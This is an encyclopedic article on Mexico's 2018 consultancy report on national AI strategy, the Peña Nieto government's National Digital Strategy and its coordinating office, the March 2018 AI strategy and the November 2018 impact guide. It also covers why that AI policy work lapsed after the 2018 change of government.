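# Mexico's 2018 report "Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico" and the Peña Nieto government's digital agenda

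## The National Digital Strategy and the offices behind it

*Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution* is a policy report that the British consultancy Oxford Insights and the Mexican organisation C Minds published in June 2018. According to Malta Business Weekly, the British Embassy in Mexico commissioned it as advice on how the country could build a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). People remember the report largely because Mexico was early to launch an AI strategy. Zapata, an executive at the development bank CAF, and Gomez-Mont, the head of C Minds, count it as the first country in Latin America to do so and one of the first ten in the world. That strategy is a separate and much shorter government text from March 2018, which later writers often confuse with the report.

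The report came out near the end of Enrique Peña Nieto's presidency, which ran from 1 December 2012 to 30 November 2018. Mexican presidents can serve only one six-year term, the *sexenio*. Voters chose a successor from a rival party, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, on 1 July 2018, only weeks after the report appeared. Each new president issues a National Development Plan, from which the ministries derive their programmes for the term. Peña Nieto approved the 2013-2018 plan on 20 May 2013 in a presidential decree, the *Decreto por el que se aprueba el Plan Nacional de Desarrollo 2013-2018* (2013), published in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación. A policy that rests only on such a plan ends with the term unless the next president takes it up.

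### The telecommunications reform and the digital strategy

Peña Nieto's digital agenda grew out of a reform of the telecommunications market. On 10 June 2013 he promulgated a constitutional amendment intended to increase competition and lower prices. It created an autonomous regulator, the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones, and made internet access a constitutional right. *Análisis de la Estrategia Digital Nacional, 2013-2018* (López Galván, 2019), a master's thesis at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), reproduces the key passages. The new Article 6 requires the state to guarantee access to information and communication technologies and to telecommunications services, "including broadband and internet".

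The same article requires a "universal digital inclusion policy" with annual and six-year targets. A transitional article, a provision on how to carry out the amendment, puts the federal executive in charge of this policy, which must cover infrastructure, connectivity, digital skills, online government, open data, telemedicine and electronic health records.

The National Digital Strategy (Estrategia Digital Nacional, EDN) was the government's answer to that instruction. Peña Nieto launched it on 25 November 2013 at the National Museum of Anthropology in Mexico City. The full text, the Presidencia de la República's *Estrategia Digital Nacional* (2013), has five objectives:

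- transformation of government, meaning public services built around the people who use them
- a digital economy
- the use of technology in education
- universal and effective health care
- civic innovation and citizen participation

These have 23 secondary objectives beneath them. Five enabling conditions apply to all the objectives: connectivity, digital inclusion and skills, interoperability and digital identity (systems that can exchange data, and a single key that lets a citizen use them), the legal framework, and open data. AI is not among the objectives or the conditions.

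Accounts of the strategy differ on the fifth objective. The government's two-page summary from the same month, *Estrategia Digital Nacional* (Gobierno de la República, 2013), lists "citizen security" as the fifth, as do some later descriptions. The difference probably comes from the parent programme for public administration, the Programa para un Gobierno Cercano y Moderno of 30 August 2013, which called for using digital means to strengthen citizen security.

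The strategy also set a measurable goal for 2018. Mexico was to reach the average of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on an index of digitalization and match the leader in Latin America, which was then Chile. The index the government adopted combines the price, reliability and reach of networks with how much people use them and how well they are trained. Mexico scored 37.05 points for 2011, last among OECD members.

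### CEDN and CIDGE

The National Digital Strategy says that earlier digital agendas lacked a body in charge, and it presents the new coordinating office as a first for Mexico. The office, the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional (CEDN), was a unit inside the Office of the President. It began work on 30 April 2013, according to UNCTAD's *ICTs for inclusive social and economic development in Mexico* (2013), so it predates both the constitutional amendment and the strategy.

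Peña Nieto appointed Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruiz as CEDN's first head. Lagunes signed the strategy's foreword and presented the strategy alongside the president. The second head was Yolanda Martínez Mancilla. IGF's *Yolanda Martínez* (2016), an Internet Governance Forum speaker profile, shows that Martínez still ran the Ministry of Public Administration's Digital Government Unit in 2016. Martínez had taken over CEDN by 19 March 2018, when ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2018), the programme of a Geneva workshop, listed Martínez as coordinator.

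Article 10 of the Regulation of the Office of the Presidency made CEDN responsible for drafting the strategy, following its progress and evaluating it. CEDN could also "orient" the ministries' policies and guidelines, issue recommendations and help set specifications for technology purchases. The article did not let it give ministries orders or withhold their money, and whatever influence it had came from its closeness to the president.

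For day-to-day coordination, CEDN used an older body, the Comisión Intersecretarial para el Desarrollo del Gobierno Electrónico (CIDGE). Ministries discussed common rules and projects in this standing commission on electronic government, partly through subcommissions on subjects such as open data and interoperability. The AI Subcommission joined them in 2018. CIDGE's legal basis was an administrative accord of 9 December 2005, two presidencies earlier. In September 2013 CEDN asked the Ministry of Public Administration for permission to coordinate the strategy through the commission, but nobody amended the accord to give CEDN a role there.

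The federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación (ASF), documented the consequences in *Estrategia Digital Nacional*, a performance audit it closed on 28 January 2019. CEDN was only a permanent guest on CIDGE. It could comment on proposals, but the auditors concluded that it had no authority to coordinate their adoption. The Presidency said CEDN had contributed to 15 digital tools during 2017, but the auditors found supporting documents for only three: a cybersecurity strategy, an update to the open data guide and an update to the government's technology rules. CEDN claimed to have worked with the responsible ministry on a new national platform of property records. The minutes supplied as proof showed only that CEDN staff had mentioned the platform as an example of available open data.

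The gap was even wider over 2014-2017, when the Presidency could not document its guidance on 55 of 58 tools. All 58 were in operation, so ministries were clearly producing tools. CEDN sent part of the evidence on the day the audit closed, eight weeks after the change of government. New officials were answering for their predecessors' files, and a missing record does not prove that nobody did the work. The finding about CEDN's legal standing is firmer because it depends on the text of the 2005 accord.

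The unit was also small. CEDN spent 20.9 million pesos in 2017, 1.4% of the budget programme that paid for the president's advisory and support staff.

### Law or presidential decision

In slides for a 2018 conference of the Peruvian business association IPAE, Martínez described the strategy as one element of a universal digital inclusion policy established by law (IPAE, *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones*, 2018). The description is accurate but incomplete, because the law protected only the general duty. The Constitution required the executive to have some policy on digital inclusion, but it did not mention the National Digital Strategy or CEDN.

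The strategy's lines of action bound federal ministries through the Programa para un Gobierno Cercano y Moderno, which derived from the National Development Plan and covered only 2013-2018. CEDN existed under a presidential regulation, which a president can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A successor could therefore let the strategy expire and could close, shrink or redirect CEDN by decree. López Obrador's government kept the names and changed the content. The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Acuerdo por el que se expide la Estrategia Digital Nacional 2021-2024* (2021) established a new plan by executive accord on 6 September 2021, two years and nine months into that government's term.

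In a 2016 review of Mexico's open data policy, the OECD recommended keeping the existing institutions to secure high-level political support and continuous funding. ASF compared this advice with the recommendations the Presidency reported drawing from it in 2017. Those recommendations dealt with file formats, character encoding and duplicate entries.

### The 94% figure

According to Martínez's slides, the strategy had 69 lines of action and had made 94% progress on them. The Office of the President tracked this progress itself on a public website, México Digital. López Galván gives the formula as lines completed divided by lines planned, which in October 2018 was 65 out of 69. The digital economy and health objectives were each at 80%, and the other three objectives and all five enabling conditions were at 100%.

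Sixty-two of the lines came from the part of the parent programme that dealt with the digital strategy. CEDN added seven more on open data, transparency and citizen participation. These additions make little difference to the completion rate. Even if all four unfinished lines were among the original 62, 58 of those 62 (93.5%) would have been completed.

The 94% is best read as the government's own count of initiatives started or delivered. Each line was marked as either done or in progress, regardless of quality or results. López Galván points out that the tally was based on the parent programme and left out the strategy's own 23 secondary objectives. One of these called for more online degree programmes and more graduates from them. The website cited the Open and Distance University of Mexico, a project of the previous government, as evidence but gave no number of graduates. The auditors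 found no written criteria for deciding when a line was complete and no one named as responsible for running the website.

Mexico scored 42.55 points in 2013 on the index meant to show whether the country had changed, and the target for 2018 was 59.29. ASF found that the Presidency had not commissioned a new calculation in any year from 2014 to 2017. An agreement with CAF to produce one was due to be signed on 30 November 2018, the last day of Peña Nieto's term, but the parties never signed it.

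### How AI joined the agenda

By then the government had made progress on other measures. In the United Nations survey of electronic government, Mexico's score for online services rose from 0.66 out of 1 in 2014 to 0.92 in 2018. Its overall rank barely changed, from 63rd to 64th, because telecommunications infrastructure stayed weak and the score for education slipped. A February 2015 decree had required federal agencies to connect their procedures to a single portal, gob.mx. According to Martínez's slides, the portal had more than 5,500 digital services, and 267 agencies published open data. López Galván cites an OECD ranking that placed Mexico fifth among 35 members for its open data policy. ASF cautioned that nobody could tell how much of this resulted from CEDN.

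The government added AI to that work later. Zapata and Gomez-Mont date the start to 2017, when the government decided to open a national conversation about the technology. They say it planned to assess Mexico's readiness, then launch a strategy and bring companies, universities and civil organisations together around it. The readiness study became the 2018 report. They wrote in retrospect, and Gomez-Mont's organisation co-wrote that report, but the administrative record is consistent with a late and modest start. None of the 15 digital tools that the Presidency listed for 2017 concerned AI. The closest was a programming contest on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies.

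AI was still paired with blockchain in March 2018, when the Geneva workshop treated both as ways to improve digital services for citizens. Martínez's slides cover AI on a single page headed "emerging technologies", along with blockchain and a roadmap for automated manufacturing. For CEDN, AI was the newest addition to a programme about putting government online, and the people who already ran the portal and the open data policy took it up. They had data and some experience of working across ministries, but they were still guests on CIDGE and had less than two years left in the government's term.

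### What counts as a national AI strategy

Here, a national AI strategy means a plan that a government has adopted and that sets out actions, the bodies responsible for them, deadlines and funding. Adoption makes the plan policy rather than advice, and the other elements let outsiders check whether it was carried out and with what resources. Zapata and Gomez-Mont list public and private funding among the things a lasting AI strategy needs.

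The National Digital Strategy of 2013 passes most of this test for digital policy in general. The president adopted it, its lines of action were assigned to ministries, and its targets were due in 2018. Its weak point was funding. The decree on the single portal, for instance, required agencies to use their existing resources.

Published sources use different standards to judge whether Mexico has a national AI strategy. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a page at George Washington University, calls the consultants' 2018 report "Mexico's national AI strategy" and lists its recommendations as the country's areas of focus. Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes*, cite the same report for an economic forecast but list the lack of a comprehensive national strategy among Mexico's critical weaknesses.

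## What the 2018 report found and recommended

### Commission and funding

The British Embassy in Mexico City commissioned the 2018 report, and the UK Prosperity Fund, an aid programme, paid for it. *AI Policy*, a comparison of five AI strategies by Rieder, Ng and colleagues, gives this account and describes the Mexican government as a collaborator. *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, by García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), also names the embassy as the client. Other sources give the Mexican government a bigger role. Zapata and Gomez-Mont, in *Mexico*, write that both governments commissioned the study through the fund. OECD and CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022) mentions only the Mexican government.

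The OECD and CAF probably relied on Zapata and Gomez-Mont, since they repeat the same five lessons from Mexico's experience in nearly the same words. The claim that Mexico commissioned the study therefore seems to come from one source, and one of its two authors runs C Minds. The versions are compatible if Mexican officials wanted the study and the embassy arranged it, and none of them describes Mexico as paying for it.

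The British government's announcement *Prosperity Fund Programme, Stimulating Economic growth in Mexico* dates the enlarged fund to November 2015 and puts its size at up to £60 million over eight years. It presents the fund as part of Britain's commitment to spend 0.7% of national income on development aid. The aims stated in *Prosperity Fund Mexico Programme* include less poverty, greater gender equality, higher productivity through technology, and more trade and investment between Mexico and the UK. Another British document, *Building the evidence base for Prosperity Fund programme Mexico*, required programmes to quantify the economic benefits to Mexico, "the primary beneficiary", and any secondary benefits to the UK.

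### Authors and method

Oxford Insights advises governments on technology and compiles the readiness index, which ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI. C Minds had an AI programme called the AI for Good Lab and later helped found the IA2030Mx coalition.

Bibliographies credit the report to different authors. An OECD reference list names Emma Martinho-Truswell of Oxford Insights and co-authors. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez credit the Mexican government alongside the two organisations, while Rieder and colleagues credit the British Embassy instead of the government. The OECD's online database of AI policies lists the report under a slightly different Spanish title, *En miras hacia una Estrategia de IA en México*, among government programmes and official guides, so a reader could easily take it for government policy.

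Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo* describes a policy meeting on big data and AI where the two organisations, CEDN and the embassy also appeared together. Chris Wolf, an embassy section head, called Mexico a strategic partner and said the UK planned to fund work there on the business environment, the digital economy and digital policy. Oxford Insights said its motive was to find a better way of life for citizens.

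The team first mapped the main organisations working on AI in government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society, then interviewed people from these groups about what was holding AI back in Mexico and where it could be useful. Malta Business Weekly, which spoke to Cristina Martínez Pinto, the director of the AI for Good Lab, reports 68 interviews. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez say there were more than 60. Zapata and Gomez-Mont, followed by OECD and CAF, say the report drew on the views of more than 80 experts. These figures could all be right if some experts contributed without a formal interview, but none of the sources explains the difference.

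These interviews are useful for finding obstacles that official statistics miss, such as a rule that stops a hospital from sharing data. But they reveal little about what the wider public wants, and people who work on AI are likely to favour spending on it. According to DataGovHub, the government did not consult the public on the plan. However, C Minds treated the report as a "living document" that anyone could edit online.

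In its March 2018 strategy, the government promised a public consultation on the report's medium- and long-term proposals. The report came out three months later, in June, so officials must already have been working from at least a draft.

### The estimate of 9.8 million jobs

According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, 19% of all jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, will "potentially be exposed to automation" over the next 15 years. Malta Business Weekly gives the period for the report's labour-market estimates as 20 years. If the exposure were spread evenly, about 650,000 jobs would be exposed each year over 15 years, or about 490,000 over 20. The periods end around 2033 and 2038, so it is too early to check the forecast.

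Researchers usually build an estimate like this in four steps:

1. They take a list of occupations and the number of people working in each.
2. They judge how much of the work in each occupation a machine could do, either for the occupation as a whole or task by task.
3. They choose a cut-off above which an occupation counts as exposed.
4. They add up the workers in the occupations above the cut-off.

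The second and third steps involve a lot of judgement. If software could do six of the ten tasks in a clerk's job, every clerk in the country would count as exposed with a cut-off of 50%, but none would with a cut-off of 70%. Exposure percentages are therefore hard to compare without knowing their cut-offs.

The 9.8 million figure is an estimate of exposed jobs, meaning jobs whose tasks a machine could technically do, and not a forecast of unemployment. An employer may still keep the worker because the machine costs more than the wages it saves or because customers prefer a person, or the job may survive with different tasks. Estimates of exposure also normally leave out the new jobs that automation creates.

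If 9.8 million jobs are 19% of the total, the total is about 51.6 million, close to all Mexican employment at the time. More than half of those jobs were informal, without the protection of labour law and social security. Wages are especially important in Mexico because many informal workers earn so little that replacing them with machines would not save money.

The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) found that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Only 3.3% of employment fell into the highest category of exposure. The 25% figure does not show that the Mexican estimate was too low, because it covers the whole world, a different technology and even slight exposure. But the consultants made their estimate before generative AI came into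 wide use, so a new Mexican study would probably find more exposure in office work, and its total could be higher or lower.

### The five areas of recommendation

The report groups its proposals into five areas, with short-, medium- and long-term horizons. Zapata and Gomez-Mont explain the aims of each area, and DataGovHub lists the concrete proposals.

The first area is governance, government and public services. The consultants wanted government to use AI in health, education and social care, in its own administration and in making policy. They proposed a steering group to set priorities and an Office for AI to help departments carry out the strategy. Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2018, could serve as a model.

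Mexico needed such a body because CEDN could not give ministries orders. A new office that could only offer support would have had the same weakness. Whether the office could do more would have depended largely on what DataGovHub calls its "administrative framework", which the report recommended that the government design. The framework would have to define the office's legal basis and powers, and whether it had its own funding.

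The report's main proposal for research and development was a national centre for AI research. Such a centre can bring together scattered researchers, let them share expensive computers, and give companies one place to go for help. The report also called for closer ties between universities and industry, incentives for research, and a survey of where Mexican organisations needed AI. The survey is a sensible first step, because without it a centre may work on problems that those organisations don't have. The report also proposed reforming intellectual property law, which affects who may copy material to train an AI system and who owns the results of joint research.

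The report paired these with a data sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers and companies can work on shared data under agreed conditions. It was meant to make sharing between researchers and industry easier. For example, a bank might let a university team study payment records there without handing over a copy. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, lets companies try out a product under an authority's supervision, with some rules relaxed during the trial.

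On skills and education, the report proposed official training programmes and certificates for civil servants. A ministry that buys an AI system needs staff who can judge what the seller is offering. The report also recommended more master's and doctoral programmes in AI and data science, fellowships for postgraduates, and AI teaching outside university computer science departments. It wanted schools to introduce coding early and teach more science and mathematics.

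These measures work at very different speeds. A short course for officials can show results within a year, but a child who started primary school in 2018 would turn 18 around 2030, only a few years before the end of the shorter of the two periods for the jobs estimate. School reform could therefore do little for the people whose jobs the consultants counted as exposed. Those workers would depend on another proposal in this area, lifelong education and training, which is the hardest to organise for people in informal work.

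The recommendations on data infrastructure, the fourth area, built on one of Mexico's strengths, its open data policy. The report recommended that the government keep maintaining and sharing core data about the country and its public services, in formats that AI systems can use. It suggested that the government consider selecting and paying for datasets in priority sectors at the "precompetitive stage", when rival companies all need the same basic resource and none gains much by building it alone. It also called for datasets that represent Mexico. A speech recognition system trained mostly on recordings from Spain, for instance, is likely to make more mistakes with Mexican speakers. The report included broadband and 5G mobile networks in this area too.

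The report recommended that INAI, the data protection authority, review and update the privacy rules or create new ones, to keep up with innovation while striking "the right balance". Innovation and privacy are in tension because AI developers benefit from more data, while privacy law restricts what they may do with it. INAI could review the rules and issue guidance, but only Congress could change the law.

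Summaries of the report differ on private data. DataGovHub says the report does not discuss proprietary data, meaning data that a company owns. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say it supports releasing "public interest data from the private sector", and the sandbox also relies on companies sharing some of their data. The most likely explanation is that the report encouraged companies to share data without setting rules on ownership.

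The last area was ethics and regulation. The consultants proposed a Mexican AI ethics council that would issue guidelines and set quality marks, labels showing that a product meets a certain standard. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez write that the council would also set limits on the use of AI. However, guidelines and labels do not normally bind anyone. The same article reports the common criticism that ethical principles for AI are vague and that most have neither legal force nor an institution behind them. A council would provide the institution, and quality marks could address some of the other problems if buyers, above all the government, insisted on them.

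The report also recommended reviewing competition law to account for the value of data. Authorities traditionally judge a company's power by its prices and its share of sales. By those measures, a company that offers a free service can look harmless while it collects data that no rival can match. A merger can combine two such collections even when both companies have small revenues. The proposal applied to the whole digital economy, not only to AI.

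### Bodies, costs and deadlines

The OECD and CAF compared Latin American countries' AI strategies on six features that make a plan easier to carry out. They did not assess Mexico because the government's strategy was not publicly available. Colombia, whose government approved its policy in late 2019, was the only country with all six. The table checks the 2018 report for the same features, using summaries by DataGovHub and by Zapata and Gomez-Mont.

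| Feature | Colombia's 2019 policy | Mexico's 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and specific actions | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable goals | Yes | None listed |
| Responsible bodies | One for each action | INAI, for data protection rules |
| Time frames | Clear periods | Short, medium and long term |
| Funding | Yes | None listed |
| Monitoring | Yes | None listed |

DataGovHub's summary links only one existing body, INAI, to a task. The steering group, the Office for AI, the research centre and the ethics council would all have been new, and the summary does not specify which ministry should set them up. It gives no cost for any of them, although a research centre and additional doctoral programmes would need annual funding.

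It is also hard to tell which proposals were urgent. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez list a review of data protection law as short-term and a national AI centre with branches in the states as medium-term. But their table combines the 2018 report with the 2020 Agenda, so these timeframes may come from the later document.

The comparison is a little unfair to the consultants, because Colombia's document was government policy and the people who approved it could assign work to ministries, while Oxford Insights and C Minds could only advise. They could still have suggested who should be responsible for each proposal and roughly what it would cost, which would have given the next government something definite to accept or reject. Instead, ministers could agree with nearly everything in the report without committing to anything.

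### Foreign funding and domestic ownership

British funding was useful to CEDN because the unit's budget was small. Zapata and Gomez-Mont argue that a government must first assess its position to make informed decisions about AI. They also see partnerships across sectors as a way to include different points of view. The consultants' work fits this view, since a Mexican organisation co-wrote the report and Mexican experts supplied much of its material.

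Rieder and colleagues describe Mexico's AI strategy less flatteringly, as a "bottom-up" effort driven by civil society and "external players" alongside the government, though they do not mean this as a criticism. They also treat the report and the strategy as the same document, so their description fits the consultants' report better than the plan that the president's office announced in March.

Declassified UK's *Britain's £75 million aid project to open up Mexican oil* criticises the Prosperity Fund, arguing that its Mexican programme served British business and noting that the energy strand was more than twice the size of any other. For example, the embassy spent £5,317 in 2018-19 to showcase British expertise in managing catastrophic risk, and programme documents linked this to preparations for opening federal disaster insurance to British insurers. The evidence shows that the fund's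 commercial aims affected some of its work in Mexico, but it concerns oil and insurance and does not show that any British company gained from the AI report.

The charge of foreign ownership is therefore a weak criticism of the report's content but a stronger one of what happened after publication. The fund's managers had to justify their spending to British ministers, while no Mexican ministry had put its own money into the proposals or had a duty to respond to them. Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that the main challenge for a strategy was "the change in administrations", and that it would need champions among public servants and legislators. The election would have come even if Mexico had paid for the report, but a ministry that had spent part of its budget on it might have had more reason to defend it.

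Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México* reports that a later embassy document again called for a national AI strategy and a public body to lead the work, this time an agency. Under the proposal, both would have strong links to the National Digital Strategy.

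## The government's own strategy and why it lapsed

### The five actions of March 2018

The Office of the President announced its AI strategy in March 2018, about eight months before Peña Nieto left office. *Legislación de IA*, a set of lecture slides on AI law, cites the text as a presidential communiqué on the México Digital website, with the title "Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial MX 2018". Zapata and Gomez-Mont list five actions:

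1. Create an AI Subcommission, led by the Office of the President, in which industry, civil society, academia and some local governments would officially take part.
2. Document how industry uses AI and what it needs, a task for the Mexican chamber of the telecommunications industry, and identify good practice within government.
3. Open the medium- and long-term recommendations of the 2018 report to public consultation.
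4. Support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
5. Promote continuity through changes of administration by working with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy.

Most of the five actions are procedural. The government promised to set up a forum, collect information, consult people and represent Mexico abroad, and it could do much of that with the staff it had. The actions do not include the consultants' larger proposals, such as a national research centre, an ethics council and changes to competition law. But the Subcommission resembles the steering group that the consultants wanted, and the study of industry resembles their proposed survey of where Mexican organisations needed AI. In March the government offered only to consult the public on the longer-term recommendations, without accepting them.

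The fifth action also shows that officials regarded an "official" national policy as something still to come.

### How a March strategy could rest on a June report

Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the president's office launched the strategy with the report's assessment and recommendations "in place". The report came out only in June, so officials probably worked from a draft or a summary. The main evidence for this is the strategy's third action, a promise to consult the public on the recommendations.

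However, that evidence depends on the exact wording of the action. OECD and CAF describe it as a consultation on AI's opportunities and challenges in Mexico, with no mention of the report. The government could have promised that without a draft. The participants' version is more specific and probably closer to the original, since OECD and CAF had not seen the strategy itself. OECD and CAF also agree that the report informed the strategy. Neither account specifies whether officials had the full text, a summary or only a briefing.

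A smaller discrepancy concerns the month of the launch. The regulatory research firm Cullen International gives April 2018, both in *New research on Artificial intelligence strategies and regulation in the Americas* (2018) and in a later update. The participants' date of March is better because they worked on the strategy. Cullen International also wrote that Mexico had "proposed" a strategy, while Canada had one in place.

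### The AI Subcommission and the November 2018 guide

The government set up the AI Subcommission in 2018 within CIDGE, the interministerial commission on electronic government. According to OECD and CAF, the subcommission was meant to set the direction of Mexican AI initiatives and coordinate action across the public administration. Officials could start without a new law because CIDGE already existed, but CEDN gained no new authority over the ministries.

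The clearest evidence of the Subcommission's work is a set of general principles and an impact analysis guide for AI systems in the federal administration, which the government published in November 2018. The OECD and the European Commission describe them in a policy database entry, *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, last updated in 2022. The entry lists CEDN, the Subcommission and the Ministry of Public Administration as the responsible bodies. Expert groups helped define the problem and design the policy.

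To illustrate the guide's five aims, suppose a federal agency wants software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks.

- Monitoring: the agency evaluates the system's effects to make sure that it achieves the expected results. Here it would check that the software finds fraud and does not simply produce more inspections.
- Transparency: the agency explains to the people who deal with the system how it reaches a decision, what benefits the agency expects and what the risks are.
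- Privacy: the designers build in ways for people to control the use of their data and consent to it.
- Equality: the agency reduces the risk of discriminatory bias that comes from the data. If inspectors used to concentrate on poor districts, most recorded fraud will come from those districts, and software trained on the records will keep sending inspectors back.
- Due process: a claimant can dispute a decision that the system has made.

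The OECD and CAF trace both documents to frameworks developed by the Government of Canada. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire about a planned system and the decisions it will affect. The answers place the system at one of four levels of impact, and the higher levels call for stronger safeguards, such as outside review or a final decision by a person. In 2019, a Canadian directive on automated decision-making made the questionnaire compulsory for many federal systems.

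The Mexican guide was not binding in this way. The database entry classes it as self-regulation, the category for codes of conduct and guidelines, and lists no budget or evaluation. The guide's voluntary status matters most for due process, because a right to dispute a decision is worth little unless some office must hear the complaint and can change the result. A voluntary guide cannot create that duty or power. Officials published it in the last month of the presidential term, so ministries had at most 30 days to apply it under the government that wrote it.

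Progress on the other actions was uneven. Zapata and Gomez-Mont credit Mexico with forming a United Nations working group in which 34 countries took part. Mexico also led a group on emerging technologies within the GEALC Network, which connects the digital government agencies of Latin America and the Caribbean. But OECD and CAF credit the national consultation on AI to the IA2030Mx coalition, not to the president's office. Before the term ended, CEDN was already sending people to the coalition for information on the strategy. Martínez's 2018 conference slides, which IPAE published, link the "national AI strategy" to the coalition's website, while the blockchain and manufacturing projects on the same page link to government sites.

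### Was it the first in Latin America?

Mexico was the first country in Latin America to announce an AI strategy. In June 2018, *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) counted 17 countries and regional bodies that had released one, and Mexico was the only Latin American country among them. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez date Colombia's strategy to 2019, Argentina's and Uruguay's to 2020, and Brazil's and Chile's to 2021.

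It is less certain whether the text counts as a national strategy under the definition given earlier. The president's office backed it, and it listed five actions and assigned some of the work to the Subcommission and the telecommunications chamber. But the participants' account of those actions includes no deadlines or funding. By that definition, Mexico had part of a strategy, and Colombia's 2019 policy was the region's first complete one.

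The lack of funding was not unusual at the time. *Building an AI World*, Kung's (2020) survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, lists 16 strategies published between November 2018 and January 2020, of which only eight came with specified funding. Kung uses a looser definition, a coordinated strategy that gives a government an overall framework for its AI policies, but treats interim documents and drafts by third parties as signs that a strategy is still in development. The consultants' report therefore could not count as Mexico's strategy. Mexico appears neither among the 16 new strategies nor among the countries that Kung found to be drafting one.

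*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), the first edition of the survey, had included Mexico, but in a group of 18 countries that had announced "a variety of forms of AI strategies". Participants were also cautious. After the report's publication, Martínez Pinto of C Minds spoke of the benefits of a national strategy in the future tense, telling Malta Business Weekly that it "will allow" Mexico to align the interests and funding of different sectors.

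### The strategy's status in 2022

OECD and CAF set out to review every national AI strategy in Latin America and the Caribbean. They identified seven countries that had or were developing one, and reviewed the texts of six. Mexico's was "not publicly available", so they relied on people who had worked on it to describe its contents. They were also unsure whether the strategy was still active policy, and could not get clarification from the Mexican government.

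This is odd, because the president's office had announced the text on its own website. The government may have taken the page down after the handover. Or OECD and CAF may have been looking for a full policy document like those other countries had published, and Mexico may never have produced anything longer than the communiqué. The second explanation fits the modest content of the five actions, but the evidence is inconclusive.

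Cullen International's *AI strategies and regulation in the Americas* (March 2020) reported no further developments since the 2018 proposal. In 2024 the Latin American AI index ILIA still listed Mexico as having no national strategy or policy. Even without one, Mexico's overall score rose that year, helped by large gains in research and AI adoption, though the country slipped one place to sixth in the region, according to ILIA's *Ficha Mexico* (2024).

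### López Obrador's government and its digital plan

López Obrador won the election of 1 July 2018, a little over three months after the strategy's launch, and took office on 1 December. (Zapata and Gomez-Mont mistakenly place the election in the spring.) López Obrador kept CEDN in the Office of the President and put Emiliano Calderón in charge of it. The National Development Plan for 2019-2024 also provided for a National Digital Strategy.

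The government published that strategy in September 2021. Its two strands were digital policy within the federal administration and "social digital policy", which was mainly about bringing the internet to people who did not have it. Its principles included austerity, fighting corruption, information security and technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on outside suppliers. These priorities help explain why AI got little attention, though the government did not give them as a reason for abandoning the earlier work.

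In *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, written around 2021, the advisory council of the telecommunications regulator (IFT) examined the key actions that CEDN had announced for preparing this plan. It found none that dealt with designing AI policy and regulation, or with doing such work in a continuous and coordinated way. The council considered coordination essential because many authorities at different levels of government would have to be involved. Universities and business groups were promoting their own projects, but the council judged these insufficient without steady government participation.

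The new government kept some involvement in AI policy. According to the same document, Mexico signed up to the OECD's principles on AI in May 2019, five months after the handover. The principles are not legally binding, and signing them required no domestic programme.

### Explanations of the lapse

The main account of why the work stopped comes from Zapata and Gomez-Mont, who write that much of the government's digital work halted after the change of administration "with a shift in policy priorities". CAF's catalogue describes their paper, dated June 2020, as an account by the initiative's leaders from government and civil society. They were well placed to know what happened, but they also had an interest in presenting the strategy as a success that others interrupted. OECD and CAF repeat the explanation but attribute it to officials involved in the work, so they do not independently confirm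 it, especially as Zapata was a CAF executive.

The advisory council's findings are a more useful check because the council worked from the new government's own planning material. They confirm that AI was missing from the announced priorities. The change in priorities is therefore well documented, but that does little to explain it, since a government can have many reasons for preferring rural internet access to an AI strategy.

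Austerity is one possible reason, though its connection to AI policy is an inference. López Obrador made "republican austerity" a central policy, and Congress passed a law on it in November 2019. Officials under pressure to cut spending would have found it hard to justify a research centre or new fellowships. But the March strategy's subcommission of existing officials and voluntary guide cost almost nothing to keep going, so a shortage of money better explains why the government did not expand the work than why it stopped.

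The government launched the strategy eight months before the handover, and for the last five of those months ministries knew that another party would take over. The guide appeared in the final month. Officials knew the strategy might not survive the transition, since they had made continuity one of its five actions. It is reasonable to infer that an earlier start would have saved it, because ministries that had used the guide for two or three years would have had staff who knew it and systems that relied on it.

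The strategy was also easy to drop because it had no legal basis or budget. The president's office had announced it by communiqué, and López Obrador could meet the constitutional duty on digital inclusion by focusing on internet access, without mentioning AI. A law might have kept the Subcommission in existence, but it could not have made a president take an interest in it, and the Subcommission would have achieved little if nobody convened it.

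Politics may also have contributed to the lapse. López Obrador campaigned against much of what Peña Nieto had done, then cancelled the half-built Mexico City airport and replaced the education reform. Officials may have seen the AI strategy and its British-funded report as another of the outgoing president's projects. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and some of it suggests otherwise. The new government kept both CEDN and the name of the National Digital Strategy, two of the most recognisable parts of Peña Nieto's digital agenda, and it endorsed the OECD principles. AI policy more likely lapsed because it had few defenders left in the government than because the president set out to end it.

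The work stopped so easily mainly because it was launched late and had a weak legal basis, and nobody restarted it because priorities had changed.

### The fall in the readiness index

Writers often cite Mexico's position in the readiness index to show the harm done by the lapse. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says Mexico fell 46 places, from 22nd in 2018 to 68th "last year", in a blog post that appears to date from 2024. It attributes the drop to the lack of a national vision or strategy.

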